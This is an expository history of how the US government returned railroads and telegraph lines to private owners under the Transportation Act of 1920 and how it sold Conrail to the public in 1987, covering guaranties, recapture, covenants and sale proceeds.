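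Nearly everyone else wanted the companies to take back their lines under stricter regulation. Railroad executives asked for rates that would cover their costs and yield a fair return on their property. An association of bondholders, mostly insurance companies, trust companies and savings banks, joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in shaping the rate rules that Congress adopted.

Meanwhile the government was running out of money to operate the lines. Early in 1919 a Senate filibuster blocked a $750 million appropriation, and the Railroad Administration postponed paying its bills. The War Department paid the Administration $100 million in claims without waiting for the usual vouchers. Congress granted the $750 million that summer, but by then the Administration expected to return the railroads soon and started no new improvements. Dixon described its work that year as the thankless task of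 holding the properties together until dissolution.

On December 24, 1919, before Congress had settled the terms, President Wilson proclaimed that the owners would get their lines back on March 1. The House and Senate had passed very different bills, and a conference committee did not produce a common text until February 18. Wilson signed it on February 28, leaving one full day before federal control ended. If the committee had failed, the companies might have taken back their lines with no protection for their income and no arrangement for their debts.

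### How Title II ended federal control

Title II of the U.S. Congress' *Transportation Act, 1920* (1920) set out how the railroads would be returned. Section 200 ended federal control at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920. The President then had to give up possession of every line and stop operating it. He also lost his powers over the companies' business, rates and equipment, except as needed to carry out existing contracts or wind up accounts. Congress left in place the 1916 law that had let him take the railroads in wartime, so he could have taken them again.

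The government also kept the boats and barges it had bought during the war for use on rivers, canals and the coast, since these had never belonged to the railroads. Section 201 transferred them to the Secretary of War and required him to continue the services they provided.

Section 202 required the President to settle all accounts "as soon as practicable". It gave him $200 million of new money, plus whatever remained of earlier appropriations and whatever the companies repaid. This was too little, so Hines asked for more within two months, and Congress added another $300 million.

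Neither side could settle without the records of the past two years, and the companies now held many of them. Section 205 therefore let the government inspect the companies' property and papers until it had finished its business with them. The companies had to preserve the wartime records, supply reports from them at their own expense, and give the inspectors free train travel. A company that obstructed an inspection faced a penalty of $500 a day.

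#### Lawsuits

Passengers, shippers and workers had claims from the period of federal control, and the owners did not want to pay for accidents on trains the government had run. Section 206 required the President to name a federal agent as the defendant within thirty days. A claimant could sue the agent in any court that could have heard the same case against the railroad. The usual time limits applied, with a final cutoff two years after the act passed. The government paid the judgments, and a successful claimant could not seize the railroad's property to collect. Shippers who thought they had paid an unlawful rate had one year to complain to the Commission.

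Congress also protected people with claims against the railroads that dated from before the government took over. The period of federal control did not count toward the time limit on those claims.

#### Debts and working capital

When federal control ended, most of the large companies owed the government money for improvements, and the government owed them compensation and other sums. Section 207 allowed the President to set one debt against the other. A company could then take up to ten years to repay what it still owed for improvements, at 6 percent interest. Other debts came due within a year.

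Such offsetting could leave a solvent company without cash. Before making any offset, the President therefore had to leave each company enough to cover interest, taxes and regular dividends for the period of control. Each company also had to have working capital of at least one twenty-fourth of its 1919 operating expenses, or about fifteen days' worth.

Suppose a railroad owed the government $10 million for new track, and the government owed it $6 million. Its operating expenses in 1919 were $48 million, so it needed $2 million of working capital but had only $500,000. The government would pay it $1.5 million in cash and set the remaining $4.5 million against the debt. The railroad would then owe $5.5 million, payable over ten years.

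The companies argued that even this was too harsh. A railroad would normally have paid for new track by selling long-term bonds, but under the offset it had to pay for much of the track at once, out of money owed to it for current operations. In 1921 the companies asked Congress to let them spread the full $10 million over ten years and receive the full $6 million in cash. President Harding supported a bill to do this, mainly because he hoped the cash would help end a depression. Dixon pointed out that the plan amounted to a new loan, which the government had no legal duty to make. The bill stalled once the market for railroad securities improved.

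#### Rates and new loans

Under section 208, the rates in force on the last day of February remained until someone lawfully changed them. Before September 1, 1920, nobody could lower a rate without the Commission's approval. This kept state regulators from cutting local rates as soon as the federal government withdrew. It also protected the Treasury, which had guaranteed the railroads' income for the same six months.

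Section 210 created a $300 million fund for loans to railroads during the transition. A company had two years to apply, and the Commission had to find that the public needed the service and that the company would probably repay. The loans ran for up to five years at 6 percent. By August 20, 1921, the government had lent $226 million. It paid court judgments against the federal agent from the same fund.

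### Six months of guaranteed income

The guaranty in section 209 covered the six months from March 1, 1920. Congress granted it because wages and prices had risen much faster than rates since 1917, and the Treasury had been paying the difference.

A railroad that wanted the guaranty had to accept its terms in writing by March 15. In most cases the government then promised that the railroad's operating income for the whole six months would be at least half its annual compensation under federal control. The Treasury paid any shortfall, and the railroad had to hand over any excess except what it needed for its *fixed charges*, the interest and rents it owed regardless of traffic.

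For a railroad with annual compensation of $12 million, the guaranteed amount was $6 million:

| Operating income over six months | Fixed charges | Treasury pays | Railroad pays | Railroad keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $1 million | $5 million | $7 million | Nothing | $6 million |
| $2 million | $5 million | $4 million | Nothing | $6 million |
| $7 million | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million | $6 million |
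| $7 million | $6.5 million | Nothing | $500,000 | $6.5 million |

The first three railroads ended up with the same income, although one earned $8 million more than another, so none of them gained by saving money. A manager who replaced worn rails in August did so at the Treasury's expense, while one who waited until September paid for them out of the company's income.

Congress anticipated some of this, so it let the Commission limit how much maintenance a railroad charged to the six months and required it to strike out any disproportionate or unreasonable expense. But the Commission could check the accounts only afterwards, and could not easily tell whether a manager had tried hard to win traffic or run fewer half-empty trains. Dixon attributed part of the railroads' poor results to the guaranty, which he thought had made managers less careful about expenses.

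Thirty-nine of the larger railroads declined the federal guaranty and kept their own profits and losses. A company had good reason to decline if it expected to earn more than the guaranteed amount, so the Treasury was more likely to support companies with worse prospects. Making the guaranty compulsory would have brought in payments from the strong companies, but it would also have removed their reason to economize.

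By Dixon's figures, the large railroads that accepted the guaranty had a combined guaranteed income of about $418 million and an actual operating loss of more than $250 million, so he put the cost to the government at $668 million. The Commission raised freight rates that summer by 25 to 40 percent, depending on the region. The new rates took effect in late August, only days before the guaranty ended, so they did almost nothing to reduce the cost to the Treasury.

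Railroads could get advances during the six months, but payments then stopped because the Treasury read the act as allowing only one further payment to each company, after a final settlement. The railroads were slow to prepare their accounts and the Commission was slow to examine them, so about $600 million was held up while companies were struggling to pay their suppliers. Congress had to amend the act in February 1921 to authorize partial payments, which a single sentence in the original statute could have done.

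### The dispute over maintenance

The government and the railroads disagreed about what it meant to return a line in equally good repair. The government held that it had kept its promise if it had spent as much on a line as the company had before the war, after adjusting for higher prices and wages. The companies wanted to compare results instead. They argued that wartime workers were less experienced and accomplished less in a day, so the same number of paid hours produced less upkeep.

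Suppose a railroad had spent $10 million a year on maintenance before the war, all of it on labor, and wages then doubled. Under the government's method, $20 million a year was enough. But if each worker did a fifth less work a day, $20 million bought only four-fifths of the prewar maintenance, and the company would have said the government should have spent $25 million.

The Commission faced the same question in August 1921, when it had to limit maintenance charges during the six-month guaranty. It favored relying on the accounts, reasoning that the contract would have included plain wording if the parties were supposed to compare the efficiency of labor, and that comparing physical results would have led to long arguments between experts.

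The government had taken the railroads in the middle of a war without surveying the track or counting the stocks of materials, so experts in 1920 could hardly compare their physical condition with that of 1917. Hines believed that he had returned the lines, taken as a whole, in as good condition as he had received them. James C. Davis, who later became Director General and handled most of the settlement, conceded that the government would have to pay something. Dixon reported that impartial experts generally agreed that ties, rails and ballast had deteriorated. Locomotives were in good order, but freight cars were not.

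The railroads eventually claimed $768 million for poor maintenance, according to Time. By July 1921 Davis had settled $226 million of these claims for $68 million, about thirty cents on the dollar. At that rate, settling all the claims would have cost about $231 million. *On the Transportation Act of 1920* (Joy, 2021) describes an October 1922 speech in which Senator Albert Cummins, one of the act's sponsors, gave a similar estimate of more than $220 million.

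Dixon took the low settlements as a sign that the companies had inflated their claims in order to bargain. That is plausible, but many of them also needed cash urgently in 1921 and may have accepted less than they were owed. A survey at the start of control would have given both sides better evidence.

### The regulation that came with the return

The guaranty lasted only six months, so Congress also changed how the Commission set rates. Under section 422 of the 1920 act, the Commission had to aim for rates that would give the railroads, as a group or by region, a fair return on the value of their property. Congress set this return at 5.5 percent for the first two years, and the Commission could add up to half a percentage point for improvements.

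Unlike the guaranty in section 209, this did not require the Treasury to pay anything if the railroads fell short, though people often called it a guaranteed profit. It applied to the average of a group of railroads rather than to any one company, so an inefficient railroad could still lose money. Even in 1925, a good year, the large railroads earned 5.9 percent on the estimated value of their property, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, a government yearbook.

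Setting rates by the average created another problem. Two railroads that ran between the same cities had to charge about the same, or shippers would switch to the cheaper one. A rate that gave the weaker company a 4 percent return might give the stronger one 8 percent. If the Commission lowered the rate to limit the stronger company's profit, the weaker one might fail and leave the towns along its line without a railroad.

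Congress therefore kept the rate high enough for the group and took back part of what the strong companies earned from it. Under this *recapture* rule, a railroad that earned more than 6 percent on its property had to put half the excess into its own reserve and pay the other half to the Commission. For a railroad with property worth $200 million, 6 percent was $12 million. If it earned $16 million, the excess was $4 million, so it put $2 million into its reserve and paid $2 million to the Commission.

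The railroad could draw on its reserve to pay interest, rents or dividends in a year when it earned less than 6 percent. Once the reserve reached 5 percent of the value of the railroad's property, $10 million in this example, the railroad could spend its half of any further excess as it liked. The Commission was to lend its share to railroads that needed capital, or buy equipment to lease to them. A company building a new line could ask to keep all the line's profits for up to ten years.

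The scheme depended on knowing what each railroad was worth, but the act was vague about that. It required the Commission to consider "all the elements of value recognized by the law of the land". Dixon wrote of this passage, "It is to be hoped that the Commission knows what this means." A railroad with a higher valuation could earn more before it had to share anything, so every company had a reason to dispute the figure. Because prices had roughly doubled since before the war, a line's valuation depended heavily on whether the Commission counted its original cost or the cost of building it again.

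The recapture rule survived its first challenge in *Dayton-Goose Creek Railway v. United States* (1924), when the Supreme Court held that a railroad was entitled only to a fair return and that the excess had never really belonged to it. Five years later, in *St. Louis & O'Fallon Railway v. United States*, the Court threw out a recapture order because the Commission had given too little weight to current building costs. That put the Commission's other valuations in doubt. Congress repealed recapture retroactively in the Emergency Railroad Transportation Act of June 1933 and had the money already collected returned to the companies.

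Recapture applied to a company's profits for as long as it stayed in business, and each year's bill required a new judgment of the company's value. The railroads could delay payment by contesting that judgment, and they eventually outlasted the rule. The fair-return rule also caused political trouble in Iowa, where farmers and businessmen blamed it for high freight rates. Joy recounts that Cummins had to defend it there in 1922. He argued that forcing a railroad to operate below cost would be an unconstitutional taking of its property.

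### What control cost and how long settlement took

Early estimates of the cost differed widely because the government had so many unsettled accounts:

| Estimate | Loss during 26 months of control | Cost of the six-month guaranty |
|---|---|---|
| Hines, April 1920 | About $900 million | Not included |
| Davis, May 1921 | Over $1,200 million | Not included |
| Dixon, 1922 | About $1,200 million | $668 million |
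| Davis, in a later report to President Coolidge | $1,123.5 million | $536 million |

Davis's later figures, reported in Time, add up to about $1.66 billion. He had still not quite closed his books, but he had settled far more of the claims than when he made his first estimate. The guaranty during the transition cost about $89 million a month, about twice the $43 million a month that federal control had cost.

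These losses are a poor measure of how well the government ran the railroads. The government could have reduced them by raising rates earlier, but then shippers would have paid instead of taxpayers. Dixon attributed the whole $200 million deficit of 1918 to timing, since higher wages applied from January and higher rates only from about July. Hines, defending his own record, argued that rates and taxes together had cost the public less than private operation would have. Nobody can check that comparison, because Dixon was probably right that the companies could not have operated successfully on their own in those years.

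The government was also a large creditor of the railroads after it returned them. It had overseen about $1.14 billion of improvements and new equipment, and the companies had paid for only a small part of that in cash. Many had objected to the 100,000 freight cars and roughly 2,000 locomotives that the Railroad Administration bought and assigned to them, saying they were too expensive or the wrong type. The companies accepted the equipment when the government agreed to finance the full price over as long as fifteen years. Dixon estimated that the government might hold about $940 million of railroad debt, and thought that such a stake could influence its policy toward the industry for a decade. But the government soon began selling some of this debt to private investors.

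Settling the accounts took much longer than federal control had lasted. A report by Davis, which President Harding sent to Congress, drew on completed accounts for 80 percent of the railroad mileage, according to the newspaper article *Uncle Sam as a Railroad Conductor*. The Director General of Railroads later issued a final report on the companies' claims with his report for 1924, almost five years after the return. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates the abolition of the Railroad Administration to July 1, 1939, when the Treasury took over its remaining work.

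### The telephone and telegraph lines

The government returned the telephone and telegraph lines much faster than the railroads. It took them over on August 1, 1918, and gave them back exactly a year later, after rates had risen and the public had turned against federal control, according to Broadband Breakfast.

On April 28, 1919, Postmaster General Albert Burleson recommended returning the undersea cables at once, and the telephone and telegraph lines as soon as Congress had passed a law to protect the companies, according to *Relinquish Control of Wires*. He then gave the companies back the day-to-day operation of their lines before that law was ready and before federal control formally ended.

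Congress finished the law on June 27. It ended federal control at midnight on the last day of the month in which Wilson signed it. This gave everyone at least a little notice and avoided a fixed date that might pass before he signed. Wilson signed in July, and Burleson issued the order for the return the day before it took effect, as *Tonight Sees End of Government Control of Telegraph and Telephone Lines* reported. The law's only other important provision kept telephone rates in place for up to four months. The law did not guarantee the companies any income.

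The telephone and telegraph lines were easier to return. The government had held them for less than half as long, and telephone exchanges stayed in place, while the railroads' freight cars had been scattered around the country. The wire companies also took back their lines after rates had gone up, and the new law protected those rates long enough for the companies to seek permanent ones. The railroads had to resume business at rates that did not cover their costs, and the Treasury paid the difference until the Commission raised the rates.

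## Selling Conrail to the public in 1987

Unlike the railroads returned in 1920, Conrail had no earlier owner to take it back. The government had to find a buyer, and it spent more than three years arguing over whether to sell to another railroad or to public investors.

### From bankruptcy to profit

Conrail ran its first trains on April 1, 1976, with more than 99,000 employees and some 17,000 miles of line from seven bankrupt railroads. In *Economic Viability of Conrail*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Dayton (1986) traced its early losses to problems that had ruined those companies. Trucks had taken much of the most valuable freight as the interstate highways spread, and federal regulation kept railroads from changing their rates quickly or dropping lines that lost money. The old companies had put off repairs to save cash, which worsened service and drove away more customers.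 Conrail took over the worn track and the commuter trains, and the law gave its workers lifetime job protection. Conrail lost $430 million in 1978, its worst year.

The government paid to rebuild the track and cover the losses by buying $3.3 billion of Conrail's securities between 1976 and 1981. Dayton put the total federal outlay at $7.4 billion, including payments to the bankrupt railroads' estates, benefits for displaced workers and some smaller items. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 gave all railroads more freedom to set rates and abandon lines. The Northeast Rail Service Act of 1981 relieved Conrail of its commuter trains, ended its workers' lifetime job protection and exempted the company from state taxes. Conrail's workers accepted wages about 12 percent below the industry's for three years, and by 1985 fewer than 40,000 were left. Conrail earned $39 million in 1981 and $500 million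 in 1984.

Thompson (1985), of the Congressional Research Service, gave six reasons for the turnaround, including better management after Stanley Crane took over in January 1981. Since most of the changes came within about two years of each other, nobody can say how much each contributed. A buyer also had to guess how much profit would remain once Conrail paid state taxes and normal wages.

### The 1981 test

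The 1981 act also set conditions for ending federal control of Conrail. Its stated purposes, in the U.S. Code's *Northeast Rail Service* chapter, included ending the duty to subsidize Conrail's freight operations "by a date certain" and an orderly return of its freight service to the private sector. The United States Railway Association, the government corporation that financed and oversaw Conrail, had to judge on June 1 and November 1, 1983, whether the company would be profitable. If Conrail passed, the Transportation Department had to sell it whole; otherwise, the department had to start negotiating the transfer of its lines to other railroads piece by piece.

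Federal ownership was to end whether or not the finding was favorable, so officials could not keep the railroad by withholding a favorable one. The threat of a breakup also gave workers and managers a reason to accept cuts. The act set a goal of saving $200 million a year on union contracts, and a union that refused cuts risked having its members' employer divided among competitors.

Conrail passed both tests. The act set dates for the tests but not for the sale, and in early 1987 the government still owned 85 percent of the company. Employees owned the other 15 percent.

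*INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 ruling against congressional vetoes, caused part of the delay. Under the 1981 act, the Secretary of Transportation could carry out a sale plan unless both houses passed a resolution of disapproval. Senator John Danforth, who chaired the Commerce Committee, argued in March 1985 that the ruling had invalidated this procedure and that a sale of this importance needed a new law. A sale would now fail if either house did not act, whereas opponents would originally have needed a majority in both houses to stop it.

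### Another railroad or the stock market

Conrail's unions made the first serious offer in June 1983. They valued it at about $2 billion, but only $500 million was cash, which they planned to borrow against Conrail's own assets. Most of the rest was tax credits that they would return to the government. The Transportation Department then invited about 112 companies and investors to bid. Ahmuty (1985), in *Conrail Sale*, counted 15 proposals by July 1984, which the department narrowed to three: the Alleghany Corporation, an investment group led by J. Willard Marriott, and Norfolk Southern, a holding company that owned two large railroads.

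On February 8, 1985, Secretary Elizabeth Dole recommended selling Conrail to Norfolk Southern, which had offered at least $1.2 billion in cash. The company also promised to keep Conrail substantially as it was for five years, with covenants on investment and service. It would pay another $375 million for the employees' shares and the wages they had given up.

Dole's main argument was that Norfolk Southern could support Conrail through the next recession, whereas an independent Conrail might come back to Congress for money. In her Department of Transportation statement, she said the department had looked for the offer that would leave Conrail strongest after the sale, because it had to provide good service in bad years as well as good ones. The price was also certain, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Conrail Sale to Norfolk Would Create Viable Railroad, Dole Argues*, she called the agreement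 "a bird in the hand". Kenneth Brody of Goldman Sachs, the investment bank advising the department, doubted that the public would buy shares in a company bound by the covenants the department wanted.

Opponents objected mainly to the loss of competition. Norfolk Southern and Conrail served some of the same territory, and a merged company could raise rates there. The Justice Department would accept the merger only if Norfolk Southern sold certain lines to two smaller railroads, Guilford and the Pittsburgh & Lake Erie. Supporters claimed in the Los Angeles Times article *Sale of Conrail to Norfolk Southern Urged by Dole* that these sales would create a second railroad running all the way between the Northeast and the Midwestern gateways of Chicago and St. Louis. The Justice Department was less sure, and in July 1985 it hired consultants to find out whether the two buyers could earn enough on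 those lines to keep them running.

Jobs were the other large issue. Norfolk Southern expected to cut about 2,500 of Conrail's 39,000 jobs, Conrail's managers predicted more than 8,000 cuts, and the unions predicted 10,000 to 15,000. Each party had an interest in the figure it gave. The unions were divided, since the president of the United Transportation Union thought a strong parent company might keep Conrail running permanently.

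Conrail's managers wanted a public offering and proposed one worth $1.4 billion. In May 1985 the investment bank Morgan Stanley offered about $1.8 billion on behalf of a group of investors, who would resell the shares to the public over five years. This plan included covenants like Norfolk Southern's, and no investor would have held more than a small part of the company. An adviser to Norfolk Southern replied that the plan would drain Conrail of cash.

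Both sides' arguments depended on whether Conrail could survive on its own. If it could not, a merger was probably the best way to keep the trains running, and competition would weaken even without one as Conrail declined. If it could, the merger would reduce competition to prevent a failure that was unlikely.

#### The Congressional Budget Office's forecast

Dayton tried to settle the question with a study published in August 1986. It projected Conrail's traffic, operating income, investment and cash for 1986 to 1995, first in a growing economy and then with a recession in 1987 and 1988. His assumptions were cautious. He assumed that Conrail could pass on only 70 percent of cost inflation to its customers, though it had recently passed on about 82 percent, and that productivity would rise 1.5 percent a year, though it had risen at least 4.5 percent in each of the three previous years.

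Conrail stayed profitable in both cases. The recession cut its net income to $279 million in 1988, but the company could still maintain its track and meet its obligations throughout the ten years. Its largest financial strain came from the government, which would collect an average of $311 million a year in interest and dividends from 1988 if the economy grew. Dayton concluded that Conrail was viable and that the Norfolk Southern covenants would have been largely redundant.

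The forecast was sensitive to the business assumptions. If Conrail recovered only 60 percent of cost inflation and productivity rose 1 percent a year, it would run out of cash in 1993 even without a recession. Dayton thought this unlikely, because managers would give up unprofitable traffic before the cash ran out. That is a good reason to expect the company to survive, but the department also wanted to protect service, and towns on unprofitable lines could still lose theirs.

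#### The end of the Norfolk Southern bid

The Senate approved the Norfolk Southern sale on February 4, 1986, sending the bill to the House. According to a Department of Transportation (1986) release, Dole wrote in May to John Dingell, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to explain why she still preferred this sale to a public offering. She also called on Norfolk Southern to accept a new agreement with considerably better terms, the result of Congress's resistance. It would yield $1.9 billion for the government, besides the $375 million for employees, and the company responded the same month.

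The House still did not act, and Norfolk Southern withdrew its offer on August 22, 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Norfolk Southern Cancels Its Offer to Acquire Conrail* (1986) quoted the company's chairman's complaint that there was "no end in sight to the legislative impasse". He also cited changes in tax law. Dole said she would now support a public offering.

Some outside supporters of a quick sale had made a similar move. The Heritage Foundation urged Congress in *Giving Conrail a Green Light* to take Norfolk Southern's $1.2 billion. In *Selling Conrail*, it called a public offering the most promising alternative if the deal stayed stalled. It pointed to Britain, where the government had won over likely opponents of its sales by letting managers, workers and customers buy shares on attractive terms. Discounted shares help a sale get through a legislature, but taxpayers bear the cost.

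*Choosing the Method of Sale* (Baldwin and Bhattacharyya, 1991) identifies three problems that tend to lower the price in a sale like this one. The bidders valued Conrail so differently that they did not really compete. Conrail's managers knew more about the company than the government or outside bidders did. The government also had conflicting aims because it held a contingent claim, one whose value depends on later events. Dole, for example, had reason to accept less money from a stronger buyer if a failed Conrail was likely to need another rescue.

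### The terms of the 1986 act

Congress passed the Conrail Privatization Act on October 21, 1986, as part of a budget bill. The U.S. Code (1986) lists its purposes as Conrail's long-term viability, continued service in the Northeast and Midwest, a sound rail system and, so far as consistent with these goals, "the maximum proceeds to the United States".

#### Price and the power to sell

Before selling any shares, the Secretary had to determine that the expected proceeds from all of them would be "an adequate amount", a finding that no court could review. The Secretary also had a goal, though not a requirement, of at least $2 billion, counting both the gross proceeds of the offering and the cash that Conrail paid the Treasury beforehand.

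The bar on judicial review protected the sale from a lawsuit in its last days, when an injunction could have scared off buyers. It also meant that nobody could stop a Secretary who accepted too low a price just to finish the sale. Congress relied instead on audits of the offering by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which could report only after the sale.

The Secretary could sell the shares in one or more offerings without Conrail's consent. She had thirty days to choose four to six investment banks to run the sale, and the act required her to pay them the "absolute minimum" in fees.

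This deadline led to an awkward change of roles for Goldman Sachs, which had advised the department since 1982. Its contract did not let it remain as adviser if it wanted to take part in a public offering, so it gave up the advisory job on October 19 and won the lead role in the offering on November 20. The bank's lawyer had been Dole's chief of staff and had helped draft the act, and Dole consulted him about the act's ambiguities between the two rounds of the competition. The law firm that replaced Goldman Sachs as the department's source of expertise had worked for 22 of the 25 banks that applied. The General Accounting Office's *Conrail Sale* (1987) examined these contacts and judged the selection fair, relying partly on the participants' own accounts. A longer deadline would have given the department more time to find advisers without such ties.

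#### Clearing the government's other claims

The government held preferred stock, debentures and notes as well as ordinary shares. Under the existing financing agreement, Conrail could not pay dividends on ordinary shares until it had retired the preferred stock, and Dayton did not expect that to happen by 1995. Few investors would pay much for ordinary shares on those terms. The Treasury's preferred shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac create the same difficulty today.

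Congress solved this problem by having the Secretary hand these securities to Conrail, which had to cancel them. In return, Conrail paid the Treasury $200 million within thirty days of the act. The Secretary could demand up to $100 million more after considering whether the company could afford it, and she took the full amount. The government gave up claims that had cost it more than $3 billion and expected to recover part of their value through a higher price for its ordinary shares.

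Taking cash out of a company before selling it raises less than it seems to, because buyers then pay less for the company. The government still gained slightly from the $300 million Conrail paid it before the sale, because employees owned 15 percent of the company and so bore about $45 million of the payment.

For tax purposes, Congress also treated Conrail as a new company that had just bought its assets at the sale price. The Heritage Foundation's *The Conrail Sale* warned that the new asset values would add an estimated $200 million to Conrail's tax bill in the next year alone, and that the loss of cash could discourage investors. The Treasury would collect the extra tax, but investors who expected it would offer less for the shares.

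#### Who would choose the directors

The act tied board seats to the progress of the sale. The existing board would serve until the end of June 1987. If the government still held more than half of its original interest on June 1, a special court that handled Conrail cases would name three trustees. From July the trustees would choose eight of the thirteen directors, the Secretary would choose three, and Conrail's two top executives would fill the remaining seats. Nobody who had worked for Conrail, the department or the Railway Association in the previous thirty months could be a trustee.

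Public shareholders would elect one director for each 12.5 percent of the federal interest sold, and they would gain the rest of the trustees' seats once the government had sold more than half:

| Part of the federal interest sold | Directors elected by public shareholders, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| Just over 50% | 8 |
| 100% | 11 |

Under this schedule the government would have lost control of the board at a definite point, while it still owned about two-fifths of the company. The trustees also gave the Secretary a reason not to delay. If she had not sold more than half by June, she would have kept the shares, but people she did not appoint would have chosen most of the directors.

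As it turned out, the government sold everything at once in March, and neither the trustees nor the gradual schedule came into use.

#### Covenants on spending and service

For five years from October 21, 1986, Conrail had to meet conditions that resembled the promises in the Norfolk Southern agreement:

- It had to invest at least $500 million a year, or its annual depreciation if that was higher. The board could reduce the amount for sound business or engineering reasons, but not below an average of $350 million a year after the sale.
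- It had to keep its property in good repair and could not put off normal maintenance.
- It could not sell or lease any substantial part of its railroad business to another company.
- When it abandoned a line, it had to offer the line for 120 days at 75 percent of its net liquidation value to anyone who would run connecting trains.
- It could pay dividends only under specified conditions.

The investment covenant required little of Conrail. The railroad had invested $574 million in 1985, and Dayton expected it to invest more than $500 million a year from 1987 to 1991, even with a recession. The covenant could stop an owner from neglecting the railroad to take out cash, but it would hardly change the plans of managers who meant to stay in business.

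The dates in the act were also carelessly set. The covenants ended five years after Congress passed the act, but the minimum investment was measured over the first five fiscal years that began after the sale. Conrail's fiscal year was the calendar year, so those years were 1988 to 1992. The covenant expired in October 1991, before the fifth year began.

Conrail had to put a clause in its charter that made continued rail service in its area "a fundamental purpose of the Corporation", and it could never amend or repeal the clause. The clause would have been hard to enforce because it set no level of service.

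#### Limits on ownership

For three years after the sale, no person could hold more than 10 percent of Conrail's votes. The exceptions included the employees' stock plan, the Secretary, and banks that held shares for resale or for customers.

Rival railroads faced more specific rules. For one year, a large railroad could not own more than 10 percent of any class of Conrail's stock or apply to the Interstate Commerce Commission for a merger. For three years, it had to vote any shares it held in the same proportion as the other shareholders voted theirs, so it had no influence of its own. After the first year, the voting rule no longer applied to a railroad whose merger the Commission had approved.

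Congress had spent eighteen months resisting a sale to Norfolk Southern, yet the Conrail Privatization Act let Norfolk Southern apply to buy Conrail a year after the offering. The Interstate Commerce Commission would then have decided whether the purchase would harm competition. The ownership rules mainly gave Conrail some time to establish itself and small investors a chance to buy shares before a rival could take control.

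#### Enforcement

Each year Conrail had to send the Secretary a certificate, signed by an executive, that it was meeting the covenants. The Secretary could sue to enforce any covenant or ownership limit. A private person who suffered "direct and substantial economic injury" could also sue, but only over investment, dividends or ownership. A shipper on a neglected line could therefore sue if Conrail invested too little overall, but only the Secretary could sue if Conrail let that line's track decay.

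All these cases went to the special court, which could limit the enforcement of a covenant if it would "substantially impair the continued viability" of Conrail. This made sense for covenants meant to preserve a railroad, since forcing a failing company to spend $350 million a year might put it out of business. But it also gave Conrail a defense when it would most want to cut maintenance. The court's power did not extend to the ownership limits, so Conrail could not avoid those by arguing that it was financially weak.

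### What the sale raised

On March 16, 1987, the banks projected a price of $26 to $29 a share. They settled on $28, and trading began on March 26. Goldman Sachs ran the offering, which was then the largest initial public offering in American history. It included covenants, although Brody had doubted that a public offering could.

The shares opened at $31.50 and closed at $30.75, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price*. The government had sold 58.75 million shares, so buyers at the offering price had gained $2.75 a share, or about $162 million in all, by the close. That was more than twice what the banks earned in fees. A trader told the newspaper that the offering price was probably set slightly low to whet investors' appetite and make the sale look better. The government might not have got $30.75 for every share, since a day's trading shows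 only what some buyers will pay for part of the stock. Sellers often price first offerings a little low, and a gain of about 10 percent does not by itself show a serious mistake.

Published accounts of the proceeds differ because they count different things. In the General Accounting Office's *Federal Assets* (1988), the banks' fee is $1.19 a share and the government's net proceeds are $1.575 billion. Dole gave President Reagan a ceremonial check for $1,575,087,500 on April 3, as recorded by the Reagan Library (1987). The figures fit together exactly:

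| What the figure counts | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, before fees | 58.75 million × $28 | $1,645 million |
| Banks' fees | 58.75 million × $1.19 | $70 million |
| Shares, after fees | $1,645 million − $70 million | $1,575 million |
| Shares after fees, plus Conrail's cash | $1,575 million + $300 million | $1,875 million |
| Shares before fees, plus Conrail's cash | $1,645 million + $300 million | $1,945 million |

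News reports put the stock sale at $1.65 billion. Dole called the $300 million "dividends" and reported a total of more than $1.875 billion, which was rounded to $1.9 billion.

The act measured its $2 billion goal before fees, and the pre-fee total of $1.945 billion fell short by $55 million, or less than 3 percent. At $29 a share, the top of the projected range, the total would have exceeded the goal by about $4 million. The goal was not a minimum, so the Secretary could go ahead at $28.

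Judging by the department's description, Norfolk Southern's final offer, which it withdrew, would also have brought the government about $1.9 billion. The public offering clearly raised more than the $1.2 billion offered in 1985, but it may not have raised more than this later offer would have. By then the stronger argument for selling to the public was that it kept Conrail independent.

#### The price and the railroad's value

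Dayton had estimated the value of the government's ordinary shares in two ways. The first added the dividends the shares would pay over ten years to the value of the company at the end of that period, both in present-day terms. This gave $3.6 billion in his main forecast, with a range of $1.1 billion to $5.6 billion. The second multiplied the company's expected earnings by the price-to-earnings ratio of other railroads' shares. The study's correction sheet put that result at $2.8 billion, with a range of $1.2 billion to $4.9 billion.

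The government received much less than either central estimate. The first method probably produced too high a value, because it discounted future money at only 2 percent a year above inflation. Most of the $3.6 billion was the company's value in 1995, which Dayton put at $2.8 billion in present terms. At a rate of 8 percent, that part would be about $1.6 billion.

Investors also valued Conrail's earnings cautiously. The offering price was five to six times the earnings in Dayton's main forecast, while railroad shares had usually sold for six to twelve times earnings. Even at the first-day close, Conrail's shares were just below that range. Its revenue had fallen 10 percent since 1981, it was losing its tax advantages, and the government had just taken $300 million of its cash. The gap between the sale price and Dayton's lower central estimate was more than $800 million, so the price depended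 much more on investors' view of the railroad's future than on the discount that produced the first-day gain.

#### The price and the public outlay

The $1.875 billion the government recovered was about a quarter of the $7.4 billion that Dayton counted as federal spending on Conrail. It was less than a fifth of that spending after adjustment for inflation, which came to $10.3 billion in 1985 dollars.

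But more than half of the spending went outside the company, including $2.8 billion to settle with the bankrupt railroads' estates and $552 million in benefits for workers. The government recovered about 57 percent of the $3.3 billion it put directly into Conrail's securities. It had also kept freight moving in a region where the bankrupt lines had carried nearly half of all rail traffic, a benefit that no sale price measures. To decide whether to accept $28 a share, the Secretary had to compare that price with what the government could expect from keeping the railroad or selling it later, not with what it had already spent.

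### After the sale

In December 1989 Congress repealed the limits on dividends, almost two years before they would have expired, but left the other covenants in place. Investors had presumably paid a little less for their shares because of the limits. The repeal gave that value back to shareholders, and the amended law did not require Conrail to pay for it. Congress can repeal a covenant that it has written into a statute, and a company has every reason to lobby for repeal once the sale is over.

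The ownership limits expired in 1990. In 1996 the railroad CSX offered to buy Conrail. The Los Angeles Times' *Longtime Suitor Makes a Rival Bid for Conrail* reported that Norfolk Southern made a rival bid of $9.15 billion, or $100 a share in cash, against a CSX offer of cash and stock worth about $88 a share. In 1997 the two companies bought Conrail together for $10.5 billion, according to Goldman Sachs.

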